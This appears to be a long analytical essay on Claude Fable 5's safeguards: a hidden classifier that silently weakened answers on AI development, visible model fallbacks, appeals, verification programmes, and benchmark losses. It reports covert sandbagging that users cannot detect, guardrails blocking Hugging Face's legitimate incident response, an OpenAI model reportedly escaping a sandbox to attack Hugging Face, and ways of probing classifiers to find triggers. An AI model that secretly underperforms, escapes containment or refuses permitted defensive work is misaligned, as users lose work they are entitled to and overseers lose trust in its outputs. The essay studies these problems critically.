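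Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards if hidden ones are harder to get past. Fable could have pretended to search for security flaws and reported only trivial ones. One good answer is that a hospital checking its own software would get the same report and believe the software was safe. But this answer also counts against the safeguard Anthropic did hide, because honest engineers rely on Fable's advice about training too. The harm to them is usually smaller, so Anthropic could still defend treating the two areas differently, but only if it rarely flagged honest engineers.

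### Errors that users can't correct

Suppose a university team asks Fable why its small language model stops improving halfway through training, and the safeguard fires by mistake. With a visible fallback, the team knows the answer comes from Opus 4.8 and can ask another model or report the error. With the hidden safeguard, it might get a plausible but wrong diagnosis from Fable and spend a week acting on it. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* similarly complains that the model neither refused nor sent the user to a weaker model.

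Secrecy also makes the classifier harder to improve. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, user complaints helped Anthropic make its earlier safeguards more precise, but users can't report a false positive they don't know about. The safeguard could also spread to more subjects without anyone outside noticing, since people who saw worse answers might blame the model. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so its staff could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests. But a reviewer who sees only a piece of training code may not be able to tell whether it is for a rival's next model or a student's thesis.

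This weakens Anthropic's claim that the hidden version had very few false positives. The 0.03% figure is an estimate of how often the safeguard would act, not of how often it would be right.

Critics also feared that academics could no longer benchmark Fable, according to Understanding AI. Someone who tested how well it could design a training system might get a low score because of the safeguard and conclude that the model lacked the skill. Outsiders would then underestimate Fable's ability to speed up AI development, the danger Anthropic gave as its reason for the safeguard. Safety researchers were also unsure whether their own work would trigger the safeguard, since much of that work involves training language models. Several told the essayist they were reluctant to use Fable at all.

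Even people whose requests Anthropic never touched had a reason to distrust poor answers. How good a reason depends on what they work on. Suppose that 5% of Fable's normal answers are poor, and 50% of its weakened ones. For an average user, with a 0.03% chance that any request is affected, the chance that a poor answer is a weakened one is

(0.0003 × 0.5) / (0.0003 × 0.5 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.3%

For an engineer at an organisation where the safeguard affects 30% of requests, the same calculation gives about 81%. Most users would therefore be wrong to blame the safeguard, but a few would usually be right. Users can't easily tell which group they are in, because Anthropic didn't say where the boundary was.

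Lambert made a more basic objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Researchers usually use "misaligned" for a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, whereas Fable would have been doing what Anthropic wanted. But in both cases the user would get a model that appears to help while holding back.

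This similarity could hide a real fault. In the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. If one of those developers had noticed that Fable's work was unusually poor, it could not have told whether the model had gone wrong or Anthropic's safeguard was working as planned. That would have made it harder for outsiders to report the kind of failure Anthropic wanted to know about.

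### Safety or competition?

The critics also suspected Anthropic of using safety as an excuse to hold back its rivals. Ball wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies had exaggerated the dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert accused Anthropic of mixing reasonable safety rules with "market entrenchment". Jeremy Howard, who runs the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while preventing others from doing so. He thought this would advance the frontier and worsen the imbalance of power.

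Anthropic gave three main reasons for the restriction:

- It worried about speeding up developers whose models would pose similar risks but might not have comparable safeguards.
- Its terms of service already ban using Claude to build competing models, which it says is standard in the industry. Technical enforcement also works on people who ignore the terms.
- It didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the US in chips and the software that runs them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes the example of optimising an adversary's chips.

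The terms of service are the least convincing reason. They include a clause on developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which someone could read as covering a student's spam filter. Anthropic says the safeguard doesn't affect most machine-learning work, so it clearly doesn't want to restrict everything the clause could cover. The terms may give it the right to intervene, but they don't explain why it should do so only in some cases.

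The national-security reason is stronger, because lawsuits and account closures may do little to deter a foreign lab. But the classifier's stated targets were kinds of work, such as building pretraining pipelines, and an American university does some of the same work as a Chinese company. National security is therefore a better reason to restrict certain foreign developers than to restrict everyone.

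The remaining concern is the fear of helping careless developers. That fear seems to be in tension with Anthropic's report that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. However, a model can fall well short of that and still save a rival months of work. The disagreement is mainly about whether the world is safer with Anthropic ahead. In an essay that the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* discusses, Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of slowing frontier development, but that it would not pause alone because less cautious developers could catch up. People who trust Anthropic's caution can accept the restriction for the same reason, but those who don't will see it as a way for the company to protect its lead.

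Howard proposed the opposite rule, which would bar the lab with the best model from using it for frontier research but let everyone else do so. He thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but the leading lab could make progress without its best model, or a rival could use that model to overtake it. The rule would still narrow the leader's advantage, and a lab that accepted it would give convincing evidence that it cared more about slowing development than about staying ahead. Exemptions for independent safety researchers would be weaker evidence of the same kind, but much easier for Anthropic to provide.

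The dispute continued after Anthropic made the safeguard visible, since the restriction stayed in place. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said it had not fully repaired the broken trust. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sided with Anthropic on this point. He thought a company could legitimately stop customers from using its product to build competing models, for safety, profit or both, as long as it did so openly.

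### Borderline cases

Anthropic described the safeguard in its public system card but didn't tell users when it affected their answers. This was much better than no disclosure, since people could object to the policy or choose another model. But the degradation was still hidden, because the card didn't help users decide whether to rely on a particular answer.

When the essayist asked Fable for its opinion, the model called a narrow, rarely used policy of this kind "defensible" but described silent weakening as more uncomfortable than refusal. Fable had first searched the web and probably read articles about the controversy, so its reply is poor evidence of an independent view.

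The policy also conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes its rule that Claude should help as well as it can or make any shortfall clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A company can train a model to follow this rule and then violate the rule itself by using software that acts on the model at runtime.

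Forethought worries that such software could also make an honest model less honest on a sensitive topic, or make an impartial one favour a government, and that it could do so for a single group or person. Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, and that they publish a "system spec", a set of standards for the whole service as well as the model. That pledge would not have prevented the Fable safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed it deep in a system card. Forethought also calls for companies to disclose such measures prominently, which would have required more than that passage.

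A deliberately vague answer is harder to categorize. Suppose someone asks how a poison works and the model gives only a general account. If it says it is leaving out details, the user knows the answer is incomplete. If it presents the account as complete, the user is misled in much the same way as a Fable user was, even if the vagueness comes from training rather than a classifier. Mowshowitz argues that every AI company invisibly inhibits some outputs, such as sexual or violent ones, so the critics were objecting to a difference of degree. He is right that training can hide a model's abilities. But outsiders can more easily discover a limit that applies to everyone, because they can ask the same question and compare answers. Such a test may never reveal a safeguard that acts on 0.03% of requests.

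When a service switches models silently, as Codex did in the first days of its rerouting in February, the second model may still be working at its full ability. But the user is wrong about which model answered, and may trust a weaker model's work as if it came from the stronger one. This can harm the user as much as hidden degradation, though the switch is easier to prove if the service keeps a record.

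A record of the switch also has to be where people will look. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that after Anthropic made Fable's safeguard visible, Claude Code still recorded switches in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to separate Fable's work from Opus 4.8's, which they could do because they knew about the fallback. A colleague who received only the finished code would have no sign that two models had written it.

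### The effect on the model

Anthropic also considered whether weakening Claude might be bad for Claude. Whether its models have experiences is, for Anthropic, an open question, which it studies as "model welfare". In the system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. It compares this to "answer thrashing", in which an earlier model repeatedly tried to give one answer but produced another.

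Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and probes of the model's internal state. Neither the version of the safeguard it launched on 9 June nor the visible fallback that replaced it increased apparent distress compared with the same model without the safeguard. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, so it is hard to judge how severe the early problem was or how small an increase the tests could have detected.

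Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible version to the hidden one but still expressed some concerns. These statements are weak evidence about what the model experiences, if anything, because training shapes how a model talks about itself. Mythos 5 made a similar point when it asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states. The probes are a partial check, but they may only detect patterns that accompany distressed language.

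The reasoning failures are a practical concern even if Claude feels nothing. Anthropic wanted to make the model less useful for one kind of work, but the prototypes disrupted its ability to reason. Anthropic expected the launched version to have "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended effect. It may well have been right, but users would have had no way to recognise or report an unintended effect.

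### The price of visibility

Anthropic warned that the visible classifier would produce more false positives because it now had to withstand people probing it, but did not say how many more. In the system card, Anthropic replaced the 0.03% estimate with a statement that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research".

One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon encountered the new version of the safeguards. Fable switched to Opus 4.8 while the reader was checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This seems to have been a false positive, but not a very harmful one. The reader thought Opus's work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

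Mowshowitz argues that many more visible interventions would be better than a few hidden ones. He imagines a visible safeguard that acts on 0.3% of queries, and a hidden one that acts on only 0.03% but makes people worry about 3%. Out of 10 million queries, the visible safeguard would weaken 30,000 answers. The hidden one would weaken 3,000 and cast doubt on 300,000. Assuming a weakened answer does equal harm in both cases, the hidden safeguard is worse overall if each doubted answer does more than 9% as much harm as a weakened one. Having to check an important piece of code a second time could easily do that much harm. Mowshowitz's percentages are only illustrations, but a hidden safeguard that rarely acts can still burden users whose answers it doesn't weaken.

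It is unclear how many mistakes the visible classifier makes now. The improvements Anthropic reported for its biology and cybersecurity classifiers in August and September don't cover requests about AI development.

The best evidence on those is that Anthropic charges for blocking them, and it charges only where it says false positives are rarest. But if the classifier is meant to cover pretraining pipelines no matter who builds them, Anthropic could count a flag on the university team's harmless project as correct.

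## Notice, appeal and exemptions for verified users

Anthropic and OpenAI usually tell users that something happened, but say very little about what triggered a flag or how common flags are. When Fable's cybersecurity classifier flags the developer's crash report, for example, the developer might learn only that something happened, or might also learn which model answered, which rule was behind the flag, and which part of the conversation triggered it. To decide whether to rely on the service, the developer also needs to know how often it flags similar work.

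### What users can find out

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did something happen? | A notice in the apps; a refusal or a marker in the API | A notice in ChatGPT and Codex; an error in the API |
| Which model answered? | A label on the reply; the model's name in the API | For rerouted Codex requests, the logs and a notice |
| Which rule was behind it? | Usually one of five categories in the API | At most the subject, cybersecurity or biology |
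| What triggered it? | Not given | Not given |
| How often does it happen? | In less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch | To "only a small portion of traffic" |

Anthropic promises app users a notice and a label for every fallback from Fable, but doesn't promise that the notice will give the category. API developers do get the category. Given the argument over safety and competition, it is surprising that Anthropic's API documentation describes the frontier AI category as covering help with "the development of competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict, and doesn't mention danger.

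OpenAI's messages vary by product and model. In some, OpenAI names the subject, as in the message that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk". OpenAI also lists a message that the request went to a fallback model, but doesn't promise to name that model.

OpenAI has also removed some of its explanations. An earlier version of its help page on extra safety checks described the account-level checks and promised that the retry option would not silently switch models. The current version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, contains neither statement. OpenAI may have dropped the promise because it removed the retry option. But if it still runs account-level checks, users can no longer learn from this page that last week's security work may be why their recipe questions are slow.

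Neither company documents a way to find out which passage triggered a classifier. The trigger may be in a file, a web page or a stored memory, in which case rewriting the question won't remove it. Anthropic is adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5, so the cause may also be the account's history rather than anything in the conversation.

Users can sometimes find what triggered the classifier by experimenting. If one of 16 attached files is responsible, testing half of the remaining files each time finds it in four attempts. But Anthropic may charge for each blocked biology request, and repeated flags at OpenAI can prolong the checks on an account. Showing users the exact passage would spare honest users these attempts, but it would also help attackers who rewrite their prompts until they get through. Anthropic hid a safeguard for this reason.

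The published rates are too general to help most users. A figure for all sessions doesn't show how often a security analyst's requests will fall back from Fable to another model, and Anthropic warns only that people doing routine cybersecurity work "should expect high fallback rates". It doesn't publish the false-positive rates it uses to decide which blocks to charge for. A company that uses the API can at least count its own blocks and fallbacks.

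### How the API records a switch

Suppose the developer sends the crash report to Fable through the API without turning on fallback. If the classifier blocks it before Fable writes anything, the response contains no answer, only the stop reason, the category "cyber" and a short explanation, such as that the request "could enable cyber harm". The other categories are biology, frontier AI development, reasoning extraction and general harms. Some blocks have no category or explanation, so the developer learns only that a classifier fired.

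With fallback on, the API records the switch in three places:

- The model field contains the name of the model that produced the returned message.
- A marker in the answer shows the switch from Fable to Opus 4.8 and the category that caused it.
- A usage record, called usage.iterations, has an entry for each attempt. In Anthropic's sample response, Fable's entry shows no output and Opus 4.8's shows 264 tokens.

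If the block comes partway through an answer that the developer's program is already displaying, the marker appears between the two models' text. The API sends Fable's name at the start, so a program that reads the name only once will attribute the whole answer to Fable.

The marker is missing when sticky routing sends a later message straight to Opus. If the developer next asks about the colour of a button, Opus 4.8 answers without Fable declining first, so there is no switch to mark. The model field and the usage record still show that Opus answered. A chat program that relies on the marker alone would label the answer to the crash report correctly, but the answers after it would appear to come from Fable.

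Sticky routing can also distort a company's statistics. Anthropic advises developers to track the gap between the number of refusals and the number of fallback answers. Suppose Fable declines 100 requests, Opus answers 90 of them, and sticky routing sends Opus another 200 messages. A simple count gives 290 fallback answers to 100 refusals, which hides the ten requests that got no answer. The developer has to count the sticky messages separately, by finding usage records with an entry for Opus but none for Fable.

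Anthropic has improved these records since June. The launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues listed three categories, with none for frontier AI development, because that safeguard was then meant to be invisible. At launch, the marker didn't include the reason for a switch. If a classifier blocked a streamed answer before it began, the stream contained no marker, so the guide called the retry "invisible", though developers could still find the switch in the usage record at the end. According to the current documentation, such a stream now starts with the fallback model's name and a marker.

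### From the developer to the customer

Anthropic's API gives all this information to the developer, who may not pass it on. Someone using an accounting program built on Fable might therefore see Fable's name on an answer from Opus, even though Anthropic reported the switch correctly.

Neither company's documentation presents its notices as a legal requirement. Business customers can require notice by contract. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) advises companies buying security products to require precise disclosure of the underlying models, data flows and guardrails. A buyer could also require the seller to report every fallback. Most consumers cannot negotiate such terms, so they depend on the developer's choices and on promises the AI company can withdraw.

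### What a wrongly flagged user can do

The quickest remedy is to edit the message and try again, since sending the same request to the same model usually produces another block. OpenAI recommends narrowing a cybersecurity request to a defensive outcome and leaving out unnecessary exploit details. This may work for a developer who wants a program to stop crashing, but not for someone whose job is to check whether an exploit still works after a repair. OpenAI also warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

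Users who turn off automatic switching in Anthropic's apps don't get an answer from Fable either, but they can decide whether a weaker model should continue their work. Someone halfway through a long program may prefer to stop.

Users can also report mistakes. Anthropic's apps have a "Send feedback" option, and Anthropic says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. OpenAI has a thumbs-down button in some products. For repeated mistakes, it asks users to send Support the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. These reports may help future users, but neither company promises that a report will change the outcome of the blocked request.

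OpenAI offers something closer to an appeal when it suspends access to a model in the API. Developers who think the decision was wrong can contact Support before the seven-day period ends. OpenAI doesn't say how long a review takes, so some suspensions may end before anyone reviews the appeal.

Users can't easily appeal a warning if they don't know what they are accused of. In the forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a Codex subscriber asked which request had caused the warning, which policy it had supposedly broken, and whether a manual review could remove the warning. They said the email didn't give them enough information to tell. One complaint doesn't show that the warning was wrong, but even a user who had broken a rule by accident would need to know which request and policy were involved to avoid doing it again.

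Reviewing individual mistakes need not take much staff time. At the flag rate Anthropic once measured, 10 million requests produce 5,000 flags. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, but if users appealed one flag in 20, reviewing only the appeals would take about 21 hours. A stronger objection is that attackers would appeal too, and would learn a little more from each decision about where the boundary lies. Reviewers would also have to read private conversations.

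Even a fast appeal may be too slow in an emergency, when a defender has to submit hundreds of suspicious-looking requests within hours.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced this problem in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, which let an AI agent system run code on one of the company's machines. The system then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

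Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the attacker's entire log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploit payloads, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

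Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and says it would usually take days. No attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems.

Hugging Face concluded that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The difference is hard to see in the log, which contains the same commands whoever submits it. The task is a better clue, since a responder wants a timeline and an attacker usually wants a working exploit. But an attacker whose break-in failed might also ask a model to read the log and explain what went wrong, so a classifier that allowed every request for log analysis would help attackers as well as responders.

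The incident is good evidence that guardrails can obstruct legitimate defence when time matters, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't name the models it tried, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported only that the blocked model came from a leading US company. Hugging Face also had an unusually good alternative, because it knows open-weight models well and has the hardware to run a large one. A hospital facing the same block might have had to read the log by hand.

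The attack is weak evidence of how well the classifiers on a public service stop criminals, although many people concluded from it that the guardrails had restrained the defender and not the attacker. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the attack to an OpenAI model that had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment used for evaluations. The attacker was apparently not a customer who had got past a public service's classifiers.

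Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to test a capable model of their own and have it ready before an incident. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, blamed the lack of exemptions. She said that no frontier provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the guardrails, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.

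Kelley's general claim was too strong. By May, OpenAI was already offering approved defenders fewer blocks on malware analysis and related work, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). But Kelley was right about the emergency itself if a company had to apply for verified access after the attack began, because approval would come too late to help. Even now, Anthropic aims to review applications for its lowest level of cybersecurity access in two days, much longer than Hugging Face's analysis took.

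### How verification changes the decision

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to show why companies want to know who is asking. Even a better classifier can't always distinguish a programmer who wants to fix the flaws from a thief who stole the code.

In one of the earlier examples, falling back to a weaker model was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 1 in 3,001. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests of this kind from anonymous users is harmful, but only 1 in 50,000 from verified security teams. The provider should use the weaker model for the anonymous users and the stronger model for the verified teams, even though the requests are identical.

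Verification also saves work. The analyst in the earlier example, who triggered three false alarms a day, would trigger about 750 in a working year. Checking that person's identity and job once is much easier than reviewing each false alarm.

Exemptions make verified accounts valuable to steal. If an attacker took over one of 1,000 verified accounts and sent 20 times as many requests as the average user, all of them harmful, about 2% of the requests from verified accounts would be harmful. That is roughly 60 times the level at which falling back to a weaker model becomes worthwhile. This risk is a good reason for the strict login rules in both companies' programmes.

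### The cybersecurity programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which it also calls Daybreak, has two:

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
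| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs | Older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
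| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | The older models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and special cybersecurity models |

Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team is a group that does this for a living.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher with a paid plan can now get Defense Access, which allows defensive work with fewer interruptions and includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. At OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so they have to use an older model if they want fewer refusals.

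OpenAI illustrated the levels with the React flaw described earlier. The default GPT-5.5 wouldn't provide an exploit. With trusted access, the model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. When OpenAI asked it to run the exploit against a live web address, it declined and offered to help check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was then releasing to defenders of critical infrastructure, built the attack and compromised a test service. OpenAI chose this example, so it shows the intended boundaries but not how reliably the models keep to them.

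Some activities stay off limits at every level. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI announced in May that its safeguards would still block activities such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that a member posted, limited the exemption to the uses described in the application. It also listed command-and-control infrastructure, the systems attackers use to direct machines they have taken over, as still blocked. The email dates from September, before Anthropic opened a level for developing offensive tools.

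An approved exemption may not take effect until someone turns it on. Companies that use Claude through the API or an Enterprise plan have to assign the exemption to a workspace or role. In Codex, OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and the user has to enable it before making a request. If a verified defender is still blocked, the cause may be a false positive, a request outside their access level, or an exemption that hasn't been turned on. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish checklists for finding the cause.

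Anthropic's help page on Opus 5 and 5.5 still lists Opus 5.5 as unavailable in the Cyber Verification Program, although the programme's own page includes it. A user who reads the help page to find out why they were blocked could wrongly conclude that applying is pointless.

### Researchers in biology

Anthropic's cybersecurity exemption doesn't relax its biology safeguards. For those, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research and development.

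The programme fills a large gap. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explained that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions, and that biology and chemistry researchers were limited to the Opus models. Anthropic was then working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models. The biology classifier is meant to catch dual-use research, so an exemption would help a virologist more than a better classifier would.

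OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower than its cybersecurity programme. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. The company considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

It makes sense to grant exemptions through institutions because a university or drug company can supervise dangerous work, while a photo of someone's passport only helps confirm their identity. But a capable scientist at a small start-up without an institutional agreement may have to use a weaker model while a larger competitor uses the strongest one.

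### Who is left out

Anthropic doesn't accept every honest defender. In October, its *Cyber Verification Program* page listed several reasons for turning an organisation away: Anthropic can't confirm who it is, it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, or it operates where someone could divert the model's capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

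These restrictions address a real danger, since a government can compel an honest company to share its access. But a hospital's security team can't change the country it works in, and criminals will still attack the hospital. Anthropic reviews every organisation for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign company that tests power grids also needs to satisfy US officials. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, which limits this problem.

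Small penetration-testing firms can also struggle to qualify for Red Team Access. A firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as recent public credit for finding a catalogued flaw. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. Someone who works alone can't meet the two-tester requirement. Individual Defense Access covers their own bug hunting, but not work for clients.

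OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key. These requirements protect against account theft, but they also mean that someone who loses every way of signing in and their recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

OpenAI removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. If an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days.

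Open-source maintainers should be among those who benefit most from these exemptions, since many companies depend on their software. They can apply for Defense Access as individuals, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. The credits help people who can't afford the model, but people who can't pass the checks still won't get access.

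### What verified users give up

Anthropic requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This adds no new burden for most organisations that already use Fable. In June, Forrester reported that the 30-day retention of Fable traffic applied even to customers with contracts for zero data retention. Anthropic has since exempted some organisations, which can use the programme for internal work without retention. It is also preparing a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

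Data retention is a particular problem in an incident like Hugging Face's, because the logs may contain working passwords and customers' private information. So even if Defense Access gets a company past the classifier, the company might still prefer to run an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't entitle an organisation to have its data deleted immediately, but the organisation can arrange this separately.

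The condition also applies to people who use Claude through other companies' products. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, the code editor turns off its Privacy Mode for any model used with the cybersecurity safeguards off. Other models in the same conversation keep the user's normal privacy settings.

Applicants to Anthropic's programme also need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. From 8 July, a separate change to Anthropic's privacy policy lets it demand similar checks from some ordinary users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The data can include a template of the person's facial geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the revised policy doesn't apply to business customers.

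The more often classifiers interrupt someone, the more that person gains from verifying their identity. Showing a passport once is probably worth it for the analyst with three false alarms a day. A web developer who triggers one flag a month has much less to gain and may reasonably refuse. When OpenAI introduced trusted access in February, it said it wanted very few users to need it. If programmers had to join to do ordinary work, the programme would become an identity check for using the product.

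People can also lose access when a provider refuses to collect identities. Techzine reports that when the US barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

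## Reliability of a service made of several models

Customers outside the verification programmes who pay for Claude Fable get a service made up of Fable, the classifiers around it, and the weaker model that takes over when a classifier fires. Their results depend on all three, so a test of Fable alone can overstate how well the service will work for them.

The size of the overstatement depends on how often tasks fall back and how much worse the service does on them:

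loss = f × (P − W)

Fallback lowers a service's overall score by f × (P − W), where f is the share of tasks that fall back, P is the score the primary model would have got on those tasks, and W is the score the service gets on them with the weaker model's help. If a tenth of tasks fall back and the service does 20 points worse on them, the overall score drops by 2 points. Customers can't normally measure P, because the classifiers stop the primary model from finishing these tasks.

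### Fable and Mythos on the same tests

Anthropic can measure the loss, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Outside testers could not do so in June, since Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out. In the system card for the June models, Anthropic gives scores for both, and for Opus 4.8, which handled the fallbacks:

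| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs, larger changes) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line coding tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled form) | 84–93% | not reported | 79–88% |

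The safeguards made almost no difference on ordinary bug fixing and computer use. However, Anthropic didn't report a ProgramBench score for Fable because the cybersecurity classifiers block the test's central task.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 falls between these extremes. It has 89 tasks, and each model attempted every task five times, for 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If the safeguards had no effect on the other trials, the whole gap of 3.7 points came from this fifth, and the loss on the affected trials was

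3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 points

This is much more than the 5.3 points that separate Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 on the full test. If the affected trials had been typical, Fable would have lost only about 1 point, a fifth of the 5.3-point gap. Perhaps the classifiers tended to fire on tasks where the stronger model was unusually far ahead. Opus 4.8 may also do worse when it takes over a half-finished task than when it starts one itself.

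Or the gap may be partly luck. The standard error of a difference measures how much it would vary by chance if Anthropic ran the test again. Treating the trials as independent, it is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 / 445) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. Two equally good services would show a gap of 3.7 points or more in about one comparison in nine. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −0.8 to 8.2 points, so on the affected trials the result could be anything from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 39. The trials aren't fully independent either, because each model repeated the same tasks. Anthropic could get a sharper answer by comparing the two models task by task, but a customer who wants to predict results on other work has only 89 tasks to go on.

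A later comparison gives somewhat stronger evidence. In its system card for the September models, Anthropic reports scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks, of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap of 5.1 points is about two standard errors of the difference. Chance would produce a gap that large between 2% and 7% of the time. Both tests show a loss, and it would be surprising if handing work to a weaker model did not lower scores, so the loss is probably real, though its size is much less certain.

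Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5, the next model down, by 8.6 points on this test, while Fable 5.1 beat it by only 3.5. A customer using Fable 5.1 for similar tasks would have received less than half of Mythos 5.1's advantage over Opus 5.

In a footnote on its launch page for the 5.1 models, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. The blogger paddo quotes the footnote and objects that the test has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic says the test emphasises computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and faster code for graphics chips. That list may not cover every task, but if it is close to complete, most of these interventions were false positives. If "earlier" means that Anthropic ran the test with an older classifier than the one it released, customers may now lose less than 5 points.

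### Scoring a blocked task

A composite service has no single correct score, because testers have to decide how to count a blocked request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes "pure" evaluations, which try to measure Fable alone, from "practical" ones, which include refusals and fallbacks. On most tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic let the weaker model, Opus, finish, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, it scored a task zero if the safeguards intervened. Fable 5.1 passed 41.7% of those tasks completely, and would probably have passed more if Opus had taken over.

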